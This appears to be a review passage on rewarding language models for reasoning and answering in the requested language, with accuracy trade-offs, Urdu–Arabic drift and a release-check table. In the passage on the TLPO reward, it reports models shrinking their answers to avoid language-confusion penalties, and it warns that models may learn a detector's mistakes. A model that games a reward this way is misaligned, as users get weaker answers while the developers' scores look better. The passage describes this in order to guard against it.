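Zhang and colleagues compared a weak and a strict reward for models that had to reason and answer in the language of a maths question. The weak reward gave 0.9 for a correct result and 0.1 for the right language, so switching to English increases the average reward whenever it raises accuracy by more than 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percentage points.

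The strict reward gave −1 if either the reasoning or the answer contained another language or the format was wrong. Otherwise the score was:

reward = correctness × (1 + similarity to the model's English reasoning)

Correctness is either 0 or 1, and another model rated the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over ten languages.

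| Training | Reasoning and answer in the right language | Correct in any language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Weak language reward | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| Strict language reward, one round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Strict language reward, two rounds | 96.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The average for the weak reward hides a sharp split between languages. Consistency was over 99% in French and Portuguese, but 1.6% in Arabic and 0% in Korean. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 0% in every language except English and Chinese.

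Compared with the untrained model, Zhang and colleagues' method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, as they say. But rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy to 65.4% after one round, 6.5 points more than the strict reward. In the smaller model, removing the language requirement while keeping everything else raised accuracy from 39.9% to 50.5%, and consistency in the five training languages fell to zero. Keeping to the language therefore reduced accuracy, though the second round and the comparison with English reasoning partly made up for the loss.

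*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that enforcing consistency lowered accuracy. In one example, a model solved a German question by mixing English and German, while a version restricted to German made faulty steps and got it wrong. *LANG* (2026) reports that making a small Qwen model restate each question in its original language raised consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. The paper's own training method, which gives the model hints suited to each language, reportedly eases this trade-off.

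These drawbacks come mostly from restricting the language of the reasoning. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical model, CURE-Med, whose training checks the language of the final answer but not of the reasoning. The reward weights are 0.65 for correctness, 0.30 for language and 0.05 for format. A model trained this way can reason in English and still be rewarded for answering in Swahili. Checking only the answer's language seems better when users never see the reasoning. If a teacher or doctor has to check the steps, the reasoning should be in a language they can read, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate.

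Rewarding a model only for keeping to the requested language can make its answers shorter, because a short answer has fewer chances to contain a wrong word. *TLPO* tested a reward of +1 for an answer with no language confusion and −1 for an answer with any. Answers by Llama and Ministral quickly became much shorter, and Gemma's shrank to about three-quarters of their original length. Developers should combine the language reward with one for correctness or helpfulness and monitor the average answer length.

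### Related languages

None of these studies reports whether its method reduces drift between related languages. The ORPO experiment taught models to prefer Korean to English. The training experiments with OLA and PULSE covered Korean, English and Chinese. *TLPO*'s script check would not detect *tamr* in an Urdu answer, so the advantages in the example above assume a better detector. Marchisio and colleagues included Spanish and Portuguese, as did Zhang and colleagues, but neither group says how often one language replaced the other.

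Zhang and colleagues examined a different question, whether training in one language helps with its relatives. After training on French alone, their smaller model gave correct answers entirely in Portuguese 34.7% of the time, up from 11.9%. They attribute the gain to shared ancestry, but training on Japanese alone raised the figure to 32.2%, so ancestry can explain very little of the gain.

The methods could work for Urdu and Arabic. For ORPO, a developer would pair each good Urdu answer with its Arabic translation, and add Hindi and Punjabi translations if the model drifts into those languages too. For TLPO, three extra tokens are too few to tell Urdu from Arabic. Continuing each candidate for 30 tokens would help but require generating 480 tokens per confusion point.

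The main danger is that the model learns the detector's mistakes. When drift is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more good Urdu answers than drifted ones. Training on those good answers as bad examples would penalize the model for writing Urdu, especially Urdu with many Arabic loanwords or quotations. Someone who reads both languages should check the rejected answers before training starts.

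### A release check

Before releasing the retrained model, the developer should give the old and new versions the same prompts, using the product's sampling settings. The prompts should cover topics and wordings absent from the training data. For a model trained to stop answering in Arabic when it should answer in Urdu, the check could look like this.

| Area | What to test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
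| Fidelity | Monolingual and cross-lingual requests for Urdu, long answers, conversations | Less drift into Arabic, and no more into English, Hindi or Punjabi |
| Other languages | Requests for answers in Arabic, Hindi, Punjabi and English | At least as reliable as before |
| Quality | Facts, reasoning and writing in Urdu and English, scored separately from language | No loss beyond a margin fixed in advance |
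| Length | The same answers | No unexplained shortening |
| Wanted switching | Quotations, code, translations, mixed-language messages, a change of language during the conversation | The model still switches when it should |

Switching languages on request needs its own prompts, because an ordinary fidelity test can give a higher score to a model that has lost this ability. *TLPO* removed any requests for another language from its training prompts and fidelity test, so its fidelity scores can't show whether the trained models still translate on request.

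Each of these prompts should require an answer in more than one language. If the user asks for a verse of the Quran in Arabic with an explanation in Urdu, an answer that leaves out the Arabic verse is wrong. If the user asks for a story with a character who speaks Punjabi, an answer with all the dialogue in Urdu is also wrong. Urdu speakers should judge whether mixed answers sound natural.

If the model handles 300 such prompts without a mistake, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 1.3%.

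An average over the whole check could hide a serious problem. Suppose the share of answers in Urdu rises from 94% to 99%, but the share of requested Arabic quotations that the model keeps falls from 96% to 71%. The developer should not release this model. The likely remedy is to add Urdu answers with genuine Arabic quotations to the preferred examples, make sure none are among the rejected ones, and retrain from the original model.
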